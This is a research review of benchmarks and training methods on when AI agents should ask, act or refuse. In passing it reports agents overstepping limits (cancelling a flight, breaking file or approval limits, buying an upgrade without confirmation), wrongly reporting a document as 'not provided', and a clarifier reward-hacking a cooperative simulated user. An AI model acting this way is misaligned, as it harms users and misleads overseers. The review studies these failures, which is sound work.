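*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) tests agents on 263 pairs of tasks that are identical except for one change, such as a missing detail, a contradiction or a broken tool. In one version the agent should act, and in the other it should refuse or ask. It gets credit only if it is right both times, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero. Choosing at random between the two can't score more than 25%.

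Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest of the 17 models at 59.5%, just ahead of Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.4%, while GPT-5.5 scored 52.5%. On average, models were right on 80.6% of the tasks where they should act and 59.1% of those where they shouldn't. Opus 4.7 was the only model that did better at holding back than at acting. Successive Claude and Gemini models improved at holding back, while successive GPT-5 and DeepSeek models improved at acting but got worse at holding back.

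Agents did best on problems with tools, scoring 61% on average, compared with 40% for missing, ambiguous or conflicting information. An agent can usually continue when a preference is missing, but a broken tool stops it.

Liu and colleagues found that models were no more likely to correctly hold back from tasks that change something, such as deleting a file (58.5% of the time), than from tasks that only produce a report (61.8%). Ji and colleagues found similar results for higher-stakes tasks. In one task, seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other.

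A refusal counts as much as a question in this test, so the scores don't measure how often agents ask. If the manager's instruction is unclear, she would much rather get a question than a refusal.

### Models from the second half of 2026

*iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 27 October 2026) tested seven models on a simulated iPhone. The phone belongs to a fictional user, Jordan Avery, and the agent receives a record of 3,051 things Jordan has done on it. Each of the 130 tasks leaves out details that the agent can either infer from this record or get only by asking. For example, if Jordan says "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow", the record reveals the restaurant but not the time or the number of guests. An agent that asks which restaurant Jordan means is over-asking, and one that books a table for two at seven without checking is under-asking.

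| Model | Tasks completely right | Details it had to ask for that it did ask for | Requests that were necessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 48% | 44% | 66% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39% | 26% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36% | 24% | 77% |
| Kimi K3 | 36% | 16% | 75% |
| Qwen 3.8-Flash-Next | 32% | 26% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 30% | 11% | 71% |
| Qwen 3.8-27B | 26% | 21% | 71% |

Even the best agent, Claude Opus 5, asked for at most 44.3% of the information that only the user could supply. It carried out 91.6% of the required actions, so it could usually operate the apps, but it often booked or bought the wrong thing.

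Guessing sometimes worked. Kimi K3 asked for 16% of the details that only Jordan knew, but got about 39% of them right. This comparison is rough because the two figures use slightly different averages. Guesses might do better in ordinary use, since the researchers had tried to choose answers that differed from the apps' default settings.

Ning and colleagues read failed attempts by two of the models and found that some agents noticed a detail was unspecified but guessed anyway. In its reasoning, Qwen 3.8-27B often considered asking, then found reasons not to. Other agents never treated the detail as a choice. One was told to book a round trip but given no dates, and it accepted the dates the app had already filled in. But agents asked 2.3 times as many questions as they normally did when Jordan's usual choice was unavailable, so, as with the broken tools, they responded more readily to an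 obstacle than to a missing detail.

Agents given more of the record of Jordan's activity asked fewer needless questions, but they didn't get better at asking the necessary ones. The share of necessary details that Qwen 3.8-27B asked for fell from 33.6% to 21.2%. Su and Cardie's Wikipedia passages had a similar side effect.

The researchers then added a separate step before the task, in which the agent listed what it couldn't determine from the record and asked about it. Claude Sonnet 5 asked for 85% of the details that only Jordan knew, up from 26%, and its success rate rose from 39.2% to 53.8%. But only 42.5% of its requests were necessary, down from 60.4%. It sent 1.37 messages per task instead of 0.24, or about eight extra messages for each extra task it got right. If each takes Jordan a minute to answer, the step is worthwhile when a wrong result would waste more than about eight minutes.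 A wrong flight booking probably would, but a wrong takeaway order that Jordan could change in a minute would not.

Huang and colleagues' October test included GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Luna, GLM-5.3 and two versions of DeepSeek V4. Its most useful result concerns constraints, such as which files an agent may open. When the researchers made these unclear or left them out, the share of tasks agents finished fell by only 2 percentage points, but the share of attempts that respected the intended limits fell by 73 points. Nobody could expect an agent to obey a rule it had never seen, so the second drop measures the risk of unclear or missing constraints more than carelessness by the agents.

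Questions would have removed little of that risk. To estimate their effect, Huang and colleagues took each attempt in which an agent asked something and replaced its result with the same agent's average result under full instructions. By this estimate, asking would let agents complete much of the unfinished work but would not prevent most of the rule violations. An agent that doesn't know the goal gets stuck and may ask, while one that doesn't know a rule can finish the job without noticing that it broke the rule. This is another reason for agents to ask about exceptions routinely, not only when they are unsure.

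### What simulated users leave out

LHAW, Ambig-SWE, HiL-Bench and iPrefBench all rely on simulated users, who have the answer to every question that matters. A real manager may not know what the auditors will check, or may be wrong about it. Simulated users also reply at once, so the agent loses no time waiting. Even the busy executive in Pu and colleagues' study replied immediately, because only the agent's prompt changed. Simulated users never tire either, so they answer the fiftieth question as carefully as the first. These differences make asking look more useful than it would be in an office. Vijayvargiya and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated user may be more cooperative than a real one.

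In another way, simulated users are less helpful than people. Ning and colleagues told theirs to answer only what the agent asked. In HiL-Bench, the simulated user replies "irrelevant question" to any question that doesn't match an item on its list of missing information. A real manager who was asked which database she meant might name the billing database and add that the agent should leave alone the records of anyone suing the company. Even a clumsy question can start a useful conversation with a person, but these tests don't measure that benefit.

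Ning and colleagues checked 89 exchanges by hand and found that their simulated user had followed its instructions in 86. The check doesn't show that real people would answer the same way.

*DRIFT-BENCH* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, February 2026) tested agents with simulated users of five temperaments. Seven models, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2, completed an average of 70% of tasks with impulsive users but only 57% with avoidant ones, who were reluctant to give details. Llama 4's success rate fell from 68% to 42%. A test with only cooperative users could therefore overstate an agent's success by ten points or more, though these temperaments are also invented.

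In Bao and colleagues' tests, asking questions helped agents that worked directly with files and databases, which they could inspect. But it lowered success by up to 25 points on tasks that used outside online services. Some agents stopped writing their commands in the required format once they began a conversation. Others mistook a technical error for an unclear instruction and gave up.

We also learn very little about read-back from these tests, because they score questions. Agents in *DRIFT-BENCH* could ask for a yes or no before a risky step, but the main results don't isolate the effect of this. Testing restatements properly would require a simulated user that misses some mistakes. A language model that compares each restatement with the full instruction might catch nearly every mistake, whereas air traffic controllers miss about a third. Researchers could program the simulated user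 to miss that many and see whether restating a task still helps.

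## Long tasks: when the missing fact arrives and what gets lost

A real manager, unlike a simulated user, may take an hour to reply, and by then the agent may have done half the job. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured how much a missing fact still helps when it arrives partway through a task. They took 84 shortened instructions from LHAW, switched off the agents' tool for asking questions, and instead inserted the missing fact as a user message, such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format."

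The message arrived 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the way through the task, based on the average number of actions the same model needed with full instructions. Each model also did each task under two other conditions, one with full instructions and one with the fact missing throughout. There were 6,048 runs in total, with three attempts under each of the seven conditions and three or four models per benchmark. Because the message arrived whether or not the agent had noticed the gap, the results show how much the fact helped, separately from the agent's skill at asking.

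### Why a late answer is worth less

Gulati and colleagues propose an upper limit on the value of a fact that arrives at time t:

value at t ≤ value at the start × (1 − C(t))

C(t) is commitment, the share of actions that depended on the missing fact and that the agent can't undo. Suppose that knowing the goal from the start would raise the success rate from 40% to 80%. If C(t) is 50% when the agent learns the goal, the gain is at most 20 percentage points instead of 40. It may be smaller, because the agent also has to reconcile old work with new instructions.

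They define C as a share of the actions taken so far, which would make the goal worthless after a single action that depended on it. A share of all the actions in the task fits their argument better. They didn't measure C directly, so the experiment can test only the predictions they drew from the limit. They expected information about the goal to lose its value fastest, because the goal affects almost everything the agent does. A missing input affects only the steps that use the data, and the agent may find the right file by itself.

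By this formula, an agent loses little by searching for the answer before it asks, because reading files and listing records doesn't commit it to any course of action.

### What the timing experiment found

The table gives pass@3 as a percentage for two of the three benchmarks. Each row combines several pairings of a task with a model.

| Missing fact | Pairings | Never supplied | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Full instructions |
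|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas: goal | 18 | 40 | 78 | 50 | 44 | 39 | 39 | 80 |
| MCP-Atlas: input | 28 | 33 | 46 | 36 | 36 | 32 | 25 | 57 |
| MCP-Atlas: constraint | 23 | 12 | 17 | 13 | 13 | 13 | 13 | 12 |
| MCP-Atlas: context | 5 | 60 | 80 | 60 | 60 | 40 | 60 | 80 |
| SWE-Bench Pro: goal | 21 | 46 | 86 | 81 | 67 | 81 | 71 | 83 |
| SWE-Bench Pro: input | 24 | 63 | 100 | 92 | 79 | 79 | 75 | 83 |
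| SWE-Bench Pro: constraint | 31 | 56 | 81 | 74 | 74 | 74 | 68 | 81 |
| SWE-Bench Pro: context | 12 | 75 | 92 | 92 | 67 | 92 | 92 | 67 |

On MCP-Atlas, agents that learned the goal 10% of the way through a task did almost as well as those that had known it from the start. At 30% most of the benefit was gone, and by 70% learning the goal made no difference. These tasks take only 6 to 20 actions, so 10% means after the first or second action. Information about missing inputs lost its value more slowly. An agent that doesn't know which table holds the customer records can list the tables and look, and what it learns is still useful when the answer comes.

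In the SWE-Bench Pro code repairs, by contrast, a goal supplied at the 90% point still raised success from 46% to 71%, probably because an agent can rewrite code and rerun the tests, so few of its actions are hard to undo. Some repairs also took only one action, so all five messages arrived at the same point, which flattens the curves too. In the simulated company, agents failed most tasks even with full instructions, and timing made little visible difference.

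The groups are small. For goals on MCP-Atlas, the fall from 78% to 50% is from 14 pairings to 9. On SWE-Bench Pro, agents without the missing context did better than agents with full instructions, presumably by chance. Gulati and colleagues found statistically significant gains only for outcome-critical goals and constraints, and only when the fact arrived by 30%.

The paper's abstract goes further than these results in claiming that clarification of any type after the midpoint leaves agents worse off than never asking. On SWE-Bench Pro, all four types still beat no clarification at the 90% point, including constraints, at 68% against 56%. The clearest case of harm at that point is missing inputs on MCP-Atlas, at 25% with clarification against 33% without, a difference of about two pairings. The body of the paper is more cautious and reports no sharp cutoff after which an answer is useless.

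An agent designed around the abstract would stop asking questions halfway through the task. But if it plans to delete the customer records as its last step, asking about the deletion is nearly as useful just before that step as at the start.

Late answers waste work. Gulati and colleagues measured what share of the actions agents took before receiving the missing fact did not appear in runs with full instructions. In the simulated company, the share rose from zero when the fact arrived 10% of the way through the run to 22% when it arrived 90% of the way through. On MCP-Atlas, it rose from 38% to 53%. Some of these actions were useful exploration, so the true waste is lower. A late fact can also lead to clumsy repairs. When agents learned halfway through a budget report that the figures should be in thousands, they rescaled what they had already written and sometimes introduced rounding errors.

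### When models choose to ask

In a further 300 sessions, three models could decide when to ask. The prompt warned that critical information might be missing and told them to use the question tool. Even so, GPT-5.2 asked in only 52% of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. Gemini 3 Flash had asked in half its attempts at Pu and colleagues' MCP-Atlas tasks, so it doesn't avoid asking in every setting. On average, GPT-5.2 first asked 43% of the way through and Sonnet 4.5 at 50%.

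Gulati and colleagues conclude that no model asks at the best time. They are probably right about missing goals in general, but these sessions are weak evidence of how much the delay hurts performance. The sessions all took place in the simulated company, where agents that learned the goal 10% of the way through succeeded no more often (11%) than agents that never learned it (12%). Sonnet 4.5 also completed more of its sessions than GPT-5.2 (11% versus 3%), even though it asked later and less often. It may have asked better questions, or it may be better at these tasks.

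### Instructions that arrive in pieces

The agents in the timing experiment usually had most of the instruction from the start. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when a user spreads the whole instruction over several messages. One conversation begins "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?" Later messages explain that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, wants 60, and loses two every 15 minutes to melting.

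They split 600 instructions this way, for tasks such as writing code, querying databases and solving school maths problems, and tested 15 models ten times on each. Scores were on average 39% lower than when the model got the full instruction in one message. GPT-4.1's success rate on database queries fell from 93% to 46%. Listing the same pieces in a single message gave about 95% of the original score, so the rewording does not explain the drop.

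The models became much less consistent but only somewhat less capable. Laban and colleagues compared each model's good runs (the 90th percentile of its scores) with its bad ones (the 10th). Scores on good runs fell by only about 16%, but the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled. Splitting an instruction in two was enough to cause this. In a smaller test with 31 fairly complex instructions, GPT-4o's score fell from 100 to 87 on good runs and from 81 to 38 on bad ones.

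Much of the trouble arose because models often answered before they had all the facts, filled the gaps with assumptions, and kept parts of that answer when the real facts arrived. If they had asked, the simulated user would have given them the relevant fact. Telling them in advance that the information would probably be incomplete at first raised scores by only about 1%, according to the conference version of the paper by Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026).

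Repeating the instruction only partly helped. In one test, the user repeated everything at the end of the conversation, and in another, the user repeated everything so far in each message. The table gives average scores on four kinds of task.

| Model | Full instruction | All pieces in one message | Pieces over several messages | Repeated at the end | Repeated in each message |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
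| GPT-4o-mini | 86.8 | 84.4 | 50.4 | 66.5 | 61.8 |
| GPT-4o | 93.0 | 90.9 | 59.1 | 76.6 | 65.3 |

Repeating the facts at the end recovered about half of the loss. That figure overstates the benefit of repetition, because the last message also told the model that its earlier answers were wrong and gave it another try. Repeating the facts in each message recovered 31% of the loss for GPT-4o-mini and 18% for GPT-4o. The same list of facts worked almost perfectly in a new conversation, so the remaining loss probably came from the rest of the old conversation, including the model's own wrong answers.

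Laban and colleagues therefore advise users to have the model consolidate everything they have told it, then take the result to a new conversation. This could work well with read-back. In these tests the user repeated the information, so nobody checked the model's understanding. If the agent wrote the consolidated instruction, the manager could correct it before a new run began. She would need to read it carefully, because the new run would not have anything the agent left out.

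Newer models have the same problem to a lesser degree. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward and found a loss of 33%, though some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python code. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) found a loss in all five models it tested, and the models that did best with full instructions didn't necessarily lose the least. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found a smaller loss of 17% in ten models answering factual questions. Giving the models documents to consult did not eliminate the loss.

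Adding requirements can also break work that was already correct. *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026) tested six models on 542 programming tasks, each an eight-turn conversation in which the requirements changed after the first turn. Depending on the model, 40% to 73% of the programs lost something that had worked earlier, and later turns rarely restored it.

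Some tasks don't suffer, though. In *FronTalk* (2026), a test of building web pages, some models, including GPT-4o, did better over several messages than with one long instruction, perhaps because each step was simpler. Laban and colleagues found no clear loss when a user sent a document for translation two sentences at a time. The effect seems to depend on whether a new message changes the work already done. The manager can safely add "and send me a list when you've finished", but "except customers who are suing us" applies to every record the agent has already handled.

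Much of the loss seems to come from a habit that training can change. *Found in Conversation* (Chen, Wu and Leskovec, 2026) trained five small models to wait or ask while facts were missing, then answer as they would have if every fact had come in one message. On school maths problems, the models reached 92% to 100% of their single-message scores.

### Handoffs between agents

Facts also go missing when one agent passes work to another. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) classified failures in 1,642 recorded runs of multi-agent systems, with a language model doing most of the labelling. Failure to ask for clarification accounted for 6.8% of the failures, lost context for 2.8%, and withholding information from another agent for 0.85%.

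These shares are small, but they probably understate the problem. A labeller can spot a missing question only if the record shows that something was unclear. If the first agent doesn't pass on an exception, the second agent's work may look flawless. The shares also depend on which failures the researchers set out to classify. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) collected failures that developers had reported on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and 63% were of types with no counterpart in Cemri and colleagues' list. However, that list distinguishes more finely between coordination failures.

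*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) covers more than 2,500 runs with newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. Each agent worked for a different person or organisation and had its own private files, so none could finish the task alone. The paper describes which failures occurred but not how often.

One failure was that agents dropped, narrowed or widened limits, such as a maximum price or a requirement for approval, when they delegated part of a job. The receiving agents then did things nobody had authorised. Lead agents also submitted their work before colleagues had replied, especially in larger teams. Some reported that a document was "not provided" when a colleague they had never contacted had it. Whether an agent contacted its colleagues depended mostly on whether it was told in the task that they had something it needed.

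The receiving agents were a weak safeguard. Some pointed out that they didn't have the files they were supposed to analyse, but others said nothing and worked from assumptions. Shekkizhar and colleagues found no case of an agent checking another agent's factual claim against a source. In the more successful negotiations, though, agents did something close to a read-back. One confirmed the terms before filing them "so our two copies reconcile line by line".

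Hospital shift changes have similar problems. Before training, doctors at the hospital in Dongola seldom passed on a plan for what might go wrong, and receivers asked no questions. The agents in these studies also tended to lose limits and exceptions, and rarely questioned what they received. We can't tell whether the doctors or the agents lose more, because the hospital observers counted what people said in every handoff, while Cemri and colleagues classified failures.

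Agents have an advantage over doctors at handoff, because software can easily attach the manager's original message every time, while a doctor going home can't leave behind a perfect memory of the day. Suppose each agent that retells the task has a 95% chance of passing on a particular exception. After four retellings, the chance that the exception is still included is about 81%. If every agent gets the original message, the last one can still read the exception there.

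The last agent can still misread its instructions, so it should also tell the agent that delegated the work what it is about to do and within what limits. The delegating agent can then catch a limit that changed as the task was passed on, but not its own misreading of the manager's message. If both agents think "clean up" means "delete", they will confirm the deletion to each other.

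## Training agents to ask better questions

Most agents in these tests could ask a useful question when pushed to, so their training is probably part of the reason they often don't ask. Several research groups have tried to change this by rewarding models for questions whose answers help. Small models trained this way ask better questions, and one matched a much larger model while asking fewer questions. The evidence comes almost entirely from simulated users.

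### Why guessing pays

Companies train language models partly by showing people several possible replies to a message and rewarding the kind they prefer. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that this discourages questions because raters see only the next reply. A reply that guesses what the user meant looks more complete than a question, and raters never see what the model would have done with the user's answer.

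If five raters read the manager's instruction about old customer records, three might take "clean up" to mean archive and two might take it to mean delete. A model that proposes archiving would satisfy three of them immediately, while one that asks which she wants would satisfy none at first but could satisfy all five one message later.

Automatic tests can have the same effect. If a test gives one point for a correct result and none for a mistake or a question, a guess with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 points on average and a question earns none. A model trained on that test will learn to guess, however much harm a wrong guess would do in real use.

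Zhang and colleagues offer their explanation about raters as speculation, and their experiment only partly supports it. They trained three small models to ask questions, using a scoring model built from more than 3.8 million comparisons of single replies. One model improved, and the other two changed little. So ratings of single replies are a poor guide to which questions are useful, but the experiment doesn't show that such ratings made models stop asking questions.

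### Judging a question by what happens next

Their remedy is to have raters judge a question only after they have answered it and seen the model's final reply. They simulated the raters using factual questions for which people had already recorded several correct answers, and treated each answer as the one a different user wanted. A clarifying question's score was the share of these users who ended up with the answer they wanted. They scored direct answers the same way and let them win ties, so that the model wouldn't learn to ask unnecessarily. In the customer-records example, asking would score five out of five and archiving three. If all five raters had meant "archive", the two would tie and the model would learn to go ahead.

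The three models scored 4.4 to 5.6 points higher with this training than with training on ratings of single replies, on a 100-point measure of how well their answers matched the recorded ones. But these models asked for clarification on every question. Versions that could choose whether to ask did so on 56% to 61% of the questions and lost most of the benefit. The Llama 2 version scored 24.3, compared with 32.8 for always asking and 21.4 for never asking. Its choices agreed with human judgements of which questions were ambiguous 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for random choices.

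Some of the benefit may also not be real. Asking raised Llama 2's score from 25.4 to 38.3 even on questions with only one recorded answer, where there was nothing to clarify. GPT-4 played the user and knew the answer. Zhang and colleagues threw out any reply that contained the answer, but a reply can strongly hint at it without stating it.

### Rewarding a question for what the reply adds

A score for the whole conversation doesn't identify which question helped. Newer methods therefore score each question separately, by how much the user's reply raises the probability that the model gives to the correct answer:

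reward = ln P(correct answer, given the reply) − ln P(correct answer, without the reply)

The reward is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability after the reply to the probability before it. If the reply raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.8, the reward is ln 4, or about 1.39. If the reply doesn't change the probability, the reward is zero. If it misleads the model and lowers the probability from 0.2 to 0.1, the reward is about −0.69.

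Only the ratio counts, so a rise from 0.01 to 0.04 also earns 1.39, even though the model will still almost certainly be wrong. The formula also leaves out how serious a mistake would be. As with other measures of information gain, a question about the name of a folder can therefore score higher than one about which database to delete from.

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, used this kind of reward to train a clarifier, a small model that watches an agent at work and decides whether to put a question to the user. The agent handled simulated customer service for a shop and an airline. Each customer had a goal that the researchers had written out in full but the agent couldn't see. Training repeated four steps:

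1. The clarifier writes several possible questions for the same moment in a conversation, or declines to ask.
2. A simulated customer who knows the goal answers each question.
3. The clarifier calculates how probable the written goal is with and without each question and answer.
4. The training program makes questions with an above-average gain more likely in future, and the others less likely.

Because a written goal may be long, they averaged the gain over its tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model reads. In one case, a customer wanted to exchange a pair of trainers and pay with a gift card. Asking her to confirm that she wanted the grey leather pair in size 10, which she had already said, scored −0.05. Asking how she wanted to pay led her to give the gift card's number and scored 0.65, meaning that each token of her goal became about 1.9 times as likely on average.

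The researchers trained the clarifier on shop conversations only and then paired it with five different agents. Average success rose from 23.6% to 27.3%, and the conversations were 0.3 steps longer. A larger clarifier without this training lowered success to 23.0%. Most of the gain came from the airline tasks, which were new to the clarifier. Success on these rose by an average of 5.4 percentage points, but there were only 50 of them, so agents completed fewer than three more tasks each on average.

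Only one agent was also tested with complete instructions, and the clarifier helped it almost as much as those instructions did. Its success rate was 15.4% without questions, 17.8% with the clarifier and 18.0% when the customer explained everything at the start. Since the agent still failed 82% of the time with complete instructions, missing information caused few of its failures.

The researchers also tried rewarding the clarifier according to another model's rating of each question. This worked equally well on the shop tasks, but success on the airline tasks fell to 8.0%, below the 14.3% that the agent managed with no clarifier, so questions that seem sensible to a judge can still make results worse.

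### What this reward overlooks

In early experiments, the clarifier learned to exploit the cooperative simulated customer by repeatedly asking "Is there any additional information you would like to provide?" The customer responded each time by revealing the next part of the goal. Deng and colleagues then switched to training with a stricter customer, who answered such questions with "No, that's all" or "Just do what I asked."

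That stopped the cheating, but it probably also taught the clarifier that broad questions are useless, when they can be useful with real people. If the agent asked the manager whether there was anything else it should know, she might remember the customers who are suing the company. The agent could learn this from a specific question only if it had already thought of lawsuits.

The reward also doesn't depend on when the clarifier asks its question. The clarifier could speak only after the agent had used a tool, which may be too late to prevent a mistake. One customer asked for a cabin upgrade costing up to $600, without saying whether the limit applied to the upgrade or to the whole trip. The clarifier asked only after the agent had bought the upgrade. The price was acceptable, but the agent had broken the airline's rule that customers must explicitly confirm such a change.

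The reward also doesn't account for the customer's time. A question that adds a little information earns more reward than not asking, even if the customer finds it very annoying. The trained clarifier still asked less often than the same model before training (1.3 times per task instead of 4.2), because irrelevant exchanges tended to make the goal look less likely and so earned negative rewards.

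### Learning when to ask

*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) combines a reward for informative questions with a separate one for asking at the right time. Its method, CIGAsk, trains a model to answer questions about documents. In one example, the user asks "What was the operating loss carryforward amount?" about a table that covers both 2018 and 2019. One model, before training, asked "Could you provide more context?", got no new information and gave a wrong total. A different model, after training, asked which period the user meant and gave the right figure.

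The first reward is the log ratio above, limited to the range from −0.5 to 2 and multiplied by 0.3. The reward for a question is therefore about 0.42 if the reply raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.2 to 0.8, and the maximum is 0.6. The second reward uses existing human labels that mark each query as ambiguous or clear. The model gains 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous query and loses 0.3 for answering one without asking or for asking about a clear query. It gets no bonus for answering a clear query straight away. The model is also rewarded for the accuracy of its final answer.

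The table gives results for a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,952 queries about company finances. The answer score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely an answer's wording matches the correct answer.

| Method | Answer score | Asked about ambiguous queries | Asked about clear queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer at once | 0.312 | 0% | 0% |
| Always ask first | 0.177 | 100% | 100% |
| Prompt that lets the model choose | 0.481 | 33% | 41% |
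| Training on example conversations | 0.581 | 0% | 0% |
| CIGAsk | 0.795 | 87% | 26% |
| CIGAsk without the information reward | 0.744 | 76% | 17% |
| CIGAsk without the bonus for when to ask | 0.736 | 17% | 4% |

After training on about 1,300 example conversations alone, the model gave better answers but never asked a question, even though many of the conversations presumably contained good ones. The bonus had by far the largest effect on how often the model asked, while the information reward made its answers after a question more accurate.

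The model asked about 26% of clear queries, and only about 16% of the queries in this collection were ambiguous. Out of 1,000 queries, it would therefore ask about roughly 140 ambiguous ones and 218 clear ones, so three in five of its questions would be unnecessary. The information reward may be partly responsible. A question about a clear query carries a penalty of 0.3, but the information reward outweighs it if the reply makes the correct answer at least 2.7 times as likely. (This threshold is approximate because the training rescales the two rewards separately.) Removing the information reward reduced the share of clear queries the model asked about from 26% to 17%.

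This method doesn't always lead to over-asking, though. After the same training, Gemma 2, a model from another family, asked about 81% of ambiguous queries and only 3% of clear ones, and its answers were nearly as good. By the same calculation, fewer than one in five of its questions would be unnecessary. Li and colleagues ran each experiment only once, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

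CIGAsk uses a frozen copy of the model to calculate the probabilities, so the scoring stays the same as the model trains. When the model scored its own questions during training, its answer score fell to 0.607 and it asked about only 23% of ambiguous queries. Deng and colleagues' clarifier also scored its own questions, but its rewards rose steadily. The problem may therefore not arise on every task, though a frozen scorer still seems safer.

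The quality of the simulated user's replies also affects how often a model learns to ask. GPT-4o normally played the user. When a very small model replaced it, only one of the eight replies that the researchers checked fitted the user's intention. A model trained with these replies asked about only 46% of ambiguous queries, compared with 87% when GPT-4o played the user. Asking less is reasonable when the answers are bad, but this result suggests that an agent trained on replies from distracted or confused users might learn to stop asking them questions.

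### Questions that users can answer

These rewards need a single correct answer or a complete statement of the user's goal. Software repairs are harder to score this way because many different programs can fix the same fault. Running an agent on the whole repair to test each question would also take too much computing. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) instead studied which missing facts matter and which questions users can answer, then built a reward from the results. They used it to train CLARITI, an 8-billion-parameter model that asks all its questions before another agent starts coding.

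The researchers began with 112 real bug reports that experts had judged badly incomplete, and sorted the missing information into six kinds. They then removed different kinds of information from other reports and ran a coding agent on 700 of the shortened reports. The agent fixed 43.8% of the bugs with the full reports and 23.7% with the shortened ones.

They used Shapley values to estimate how much each kind of information contributed. These values divide the credit for a result among several factors by averaging what each adds in different combinations with the others. Error information, such as the exact message a program gives when it crashes, had the highest value at 0.183, followed by details of how to make the repair at 0.098 and a description of what the program should do instead at 0.057. An error message often names the file where the program failed, so the agent doesn't have to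 search for it. The margins of error overlap, so the ranking is only approximate.

The paper is inconsistent about how often people leave out each kind of information. In the text, 65% of the incomplete reports lack a description of the expected behaviour and 33% lack error information, but a table has these figures the other way round. Vijayvargiya and colleagues use the figures in the text to argue that the information people most often omit is not what the agent most needs. If the table is right, error information is both what people most often omit and what the agent most needs.

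They next looked at what makes a question answerable. They couldn't ask the people who had filed the reports, so they counted a question as answerable if the full report contained the answer and the shortened one didn't. Answerable questions tended to be about something the user could see or copy, such as the Python version or the text of an error message. Unanswerable ones were about the program's inner workings, such as the order in which its components run. Similarly, the manager can probably say which database she uses at work, but not which other tables depend on it.

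CLARITI's reward has four parts of equal weight: whether the report already answers the questions, whether they are specific to this report, whether the user could answer them, and whether they ask for the kinds of information that matter most. The first two also have a cutoff, and a set of questions that misses either one gets no reward. For instance, a set gets nothing if more than half of its questions ask for something the report already says. Without this cutoff, a model could score well by asking about things the user has already explained, because the user could easily answer.

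The table gives results for 250 shortened reports, with the same coding agent throughout.

| Who asked the questions | Faults repaired | Questions per report |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Nobody (full report supplied) | 41.6% | 0 |

CLARITI and GPT-5 were effectively equal, with a difference of three repairs, but CLARITI used 41% fewer questions. About 26% of its questions were about error information, compared with 10% of GPT-5's.

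Even so, by the researchers' definition, only about 37% of each model's questions were answerable. On average, CLARITI got roughly one useful answer per report and GPT-5 nearly two, but the agent did equally well with either. A real user would also have had to read about two questions per report from CLARITI that they couldn't answer.

Removing the reward for answerable questions cut the repair rate to 24.4%, hardly better than asking nothing. Vijayvargiya and colleagues think that unanswerable questions clutter the agent's instructions and confuse it. They may be right, but the share of answerable questions fell only from 37% to 34%, and GPT-5 nano had a repair rate of 29.6% with the same 34% share. Either this measure misses something important about the questions, or chance differences between training runs caused part of the drop.

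The general approach could work outside software. A company could take the instructions for a few hundred finished jobs, remove one kind of detail at a time, and see which omissions lead its agent to the wrong result. For customer records, the cutoff date might matter much less than the list of exceptions. The agent could then focus its questions on the details that turned out to matter.

### Leaving the model as it is

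Most companies use a model that somebody else trained and can change only the instructions and software around it. They can still give a separate agent the job of finding gaps in the instructions. Edwards and Schuster (2026) tested this in *Ask or Assume?*, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 on shortened bug reports. The two agents together fixed 69.4% of the bugs, compared with 61.2% for a standard single agent. Edwards and Schuster describe this as closing the gap with agents that have full instructions. The system also asked few questions about simple tasks and more about complex ones.

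A separate agent can still overlook gaps. According to *CONTRA* (2026), the *Ask or Assume?* method often misses necessary questions. CONTRA first looks for a wide range of possible questions, then filters out the unnecessary ones. On a coding test with a limit of five questions, it was the best at asking necessary questions while avoiding unnecessary ones with each of four models (GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro). The score covers only the questions, so it doesn't show how many more programs would work.

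Another option is to have the agent report two kinds of uncertainty. An agent shopping for a shirt may have low confidence because the shop sells forty similar shirts, or because the user never mentioned a colour. More searching can help the agent choose between similar shirts, but only the user can say which colour they want. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, therefore told agents to score how incomplete the request was separately from their confidence in the next action. The agent had to ask if the score for incompleteness reached 0.5.

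Matsnev tested five models on shopping and household tasks, half of which lacked a detail. The score for asking at the right times combines precision and recall, as Ask-F1 does. With two numbers instead of a single confidence rating, the average score rose from 0.39 to 0.68 on the household tasks and from 0.18 to 0.46 on the shopping tasks. But GPT-5.1 barely improved at shopping. It asked about only a tenth of the incomplete requests, and most of its questions concerned complete ones.

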